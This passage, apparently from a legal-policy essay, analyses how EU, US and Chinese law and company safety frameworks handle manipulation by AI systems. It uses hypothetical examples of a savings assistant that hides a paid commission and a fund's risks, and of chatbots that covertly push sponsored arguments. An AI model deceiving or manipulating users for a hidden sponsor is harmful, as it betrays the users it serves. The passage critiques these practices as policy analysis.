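Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act doesn't ban manipulation that is unlikely to do serious harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasting. Unintended harm counts and other laws still apply, so the law blog Privacy World goes a little too far when it says the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that isn't intended to cause harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's threshold as high, with some highly subjective elements.

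The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would catch ordinary advertising. Perfume advertisements appeal to insecurity, and shops end their prices in 99 cents because of how people read numbers. If exploiting a bias were enough, many advertisers would face the AI Act's largest fines, which reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

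This reply shows that removing the harm condition and changing nothing else would be risky, but not that every ban on manipulation needs such a condition. EU consumer law has prohibited misleading commercial practices since 2005 without requiring significant harm, and advertising has continued. It would be better to ban a few specific practices outright, such as taking payment for a recommendation without telling the recipient. Ordinary advertising would clearly be allowed, because people can see that it is advertising.

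### Enforcement and the changes of December 2026

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2, 2025, and anyone may complain to them. Responsibility is spread across different bodies. In Ireland, for example, a bill published in February 2026 would give the central bank cases involving financial services and divide other prohibited practices among a media regulator, the data protection authority and a body for workplace disputes. An Irish saver would complain to the central bank, but a user of a political chatbot might first have to find out which body is responsible.

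In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. In October, Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the headline is right, no authority had publicly used the manipulation ban by then.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team for testing what many different models might do to millions of people over long conversations.

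Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 leave the wording of the manipulation ban unchanged, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they do not suspend or delay it. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed who enforces the ban. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would usually oversee a chatbot that a company runs on its own model, while a national authority would still oversee the budgeting app, which runs on another company's model.

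The amendments also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material and those that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026. On the same day, a grace period ended for older generative systems, whose providers must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the bans and the end of the grace period.

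The two new bans do not concern manipulation, but a rule against undisclosed sponsorship could follow their design. Neither ban requires proof of significant harm, because the legislators treated the practice itself as abuse. Both cover a provider that never meant its system to produce such images, provided that the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the same test for sponsorship, if matched accounts repeatedly received slanted advice, the result would be reproducible, and the owner would have to show what it had done to prevent it.

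### European rules that catch what Article 5 misses

Consumer law gives the saver her best chance of a finding against the app. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that mislead consumers, including by omission, if they are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The saver does not have to have suffered significant harm. Leaving out the commission and the fund's bad year would probably meet the test. The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely posing as a consumer. That ban covers the couple in the café almost exactly, whether or not the man bought the car.

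Financial rules may help the saver more directly. If the app counts as giving investment advice under the EU's directive on financial markets, its owner must check that a recommended fund suits the customer and disclose payments from the fund's manager. An adviser who ignored her need for a car or hid the commission would breach these rules.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The duty to assess risks suits harms that are small for each person but affect many people, since nobody has to identify a victim. But the Act applies to intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary budgeting app. Data protection law does, and the Future of Privacy Forum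 points out that that law's fairness principle already forbids misleading people about how a company uses their data, as the assistant did when it asked the saver about her plans as if to advise her and then used her answer to sell.

A separate regulation on political advertising requires ads to be labelled and restricts the use of personal data to target them. A campaign that paid for a chatbot's hidden arguments would probably violate the labelling requirement. The rules would be harder to apply if the operator was promoting a cause it believed in without being paid, because it might be unclear whether the arguments were advertising.

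The AI Act also requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that the people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has generally applied since August 2026, whether or not anyone is harmed. It would not help the saver, who knew she was talking to an assistant. The carmaker might argue that the duty does not cover a couple who speak only to each other, because they do not interact with the man at the next table.

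#### Compensation for defective software

Unlike these rules, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive is mainly about compensation. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

The directive helps when records are missing. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For a claim about a chatbot, this could include prompts, logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective, although the company may try to prove otherwise.

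The saver still could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss, such as a fall in the value of a fund. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A user diagnosed with depression caused by her companion app would therefore have a better claim under the directive than a saver who lost everything. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a second directive, on fault-based claims involving AI, which might have partly filled this gap. The saver would have to rely on her own country's contract and liability law.

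### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation by AI. The main rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which predates AI and forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. As in European consumer law, a deception case does not require a large loss. An unfairness case requires substantial injury, but a small harm to many people can be enough. The European Commission, by contrast, has suggested that each individual's harm must be significant.

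Under the FTC's endorsement guides, anyone who recommends a product should also clearly disclose a payment that the audience would not expect. The savings assistant's commission is such a payment, and so is whatever the carmaker paid for the couple in the café. These rules protect people as consumers, so they would not stop a chatbot from quietly arguing for a tax reform. A law that tried to would also have to satisfy the constitutional protection of political speech.

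Some states have filled particular gaps:

- California has since 2019 forbidden the use of bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.
- A Utah law of 2025 forbids mental-health chatbots to advertise a product in conversation unless they identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship.
- New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require notices that the companion is not human and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.
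- A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids AI systems that intentionally aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

Most of these laws regulate extreme harm or whether an AI identifies itself as one. Telling a user every three hours that her companion is software does not reveal what it is trying to get her to do. Utah's law is the most useful model for hidden goals because it requires disclosure of the sponsor, but it covers only one kind of chatbot. The Texas law depends on intent, so it would be hard to apply to a tactic that a model learned in training.

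China's rules name more forms of manipulation. Since 2022, its regulation on recommendation algorithms has forbidden companies from using them to lead people into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft forbade providers from pushing users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps", and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. It had no equivalent of the EU's "significant harm" threshold.

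The drawback of such a broad rule is that somebody has to decide which decisions are unreasonable. The same draft restricted content that the state considers a threat to national security or social order, and a government that decides what counts as manipulation can use that power against speech it dislikes. It is also unclear whether the draft would have covered the savings assistant, which was polite but did not pretend to be anyone's friend.

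### Manipulation as a risk of the model itself

The laws discussed so far mostly deal with what a product does to people, whereas the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with what a model would be able to do. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

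The code addresses manipulation on a larger scale than Article 5 does. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations, or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Each signatory defines measurable levels of risk in advance, tests its model against them, decides before release whether the risk is acceptable, and reports the results to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Because each company defines its own levels, two companies could measure the same ability and disagree about whether it is safe.

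Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. This triggers a review of whether the company's safeguards are good enough for release. The company measures how effectively its models manipulate people in randomised experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. It also publishes safety reports on its major models.

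Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. In the company's finance experiments, the same model won over far more people than slanted cards did. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns severe real-world harm, while the experiments involved imaginary money. But they show how much influence a model can have before this kind of rule requires anyone to act.

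In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks, and left the problem to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. One argument for this change is that a capability test reveals little about manipulation, which depends on the goal that persuasion serves. An honest adviser and a dishonest one may be equally persuasive. The drawback is that a general rise in persuasive power no longer triggers a review under that framework.

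Rules about conduct address the saver's problem more directly. *Claude's Constitution* allows businesses that build on Anthropic's model to limit what it does and give it a persona, but not to turn it against its users. It tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, whatever a business has instructed. A budgeting app that ordered a model with this rule to hide the fund's risks would be ordering it to break the rule. The rule applies however small the harm, but the saver can't enforce it, and it protects her only if the model recognises that an ordinary-looking instruction to recommend a fund works against her.
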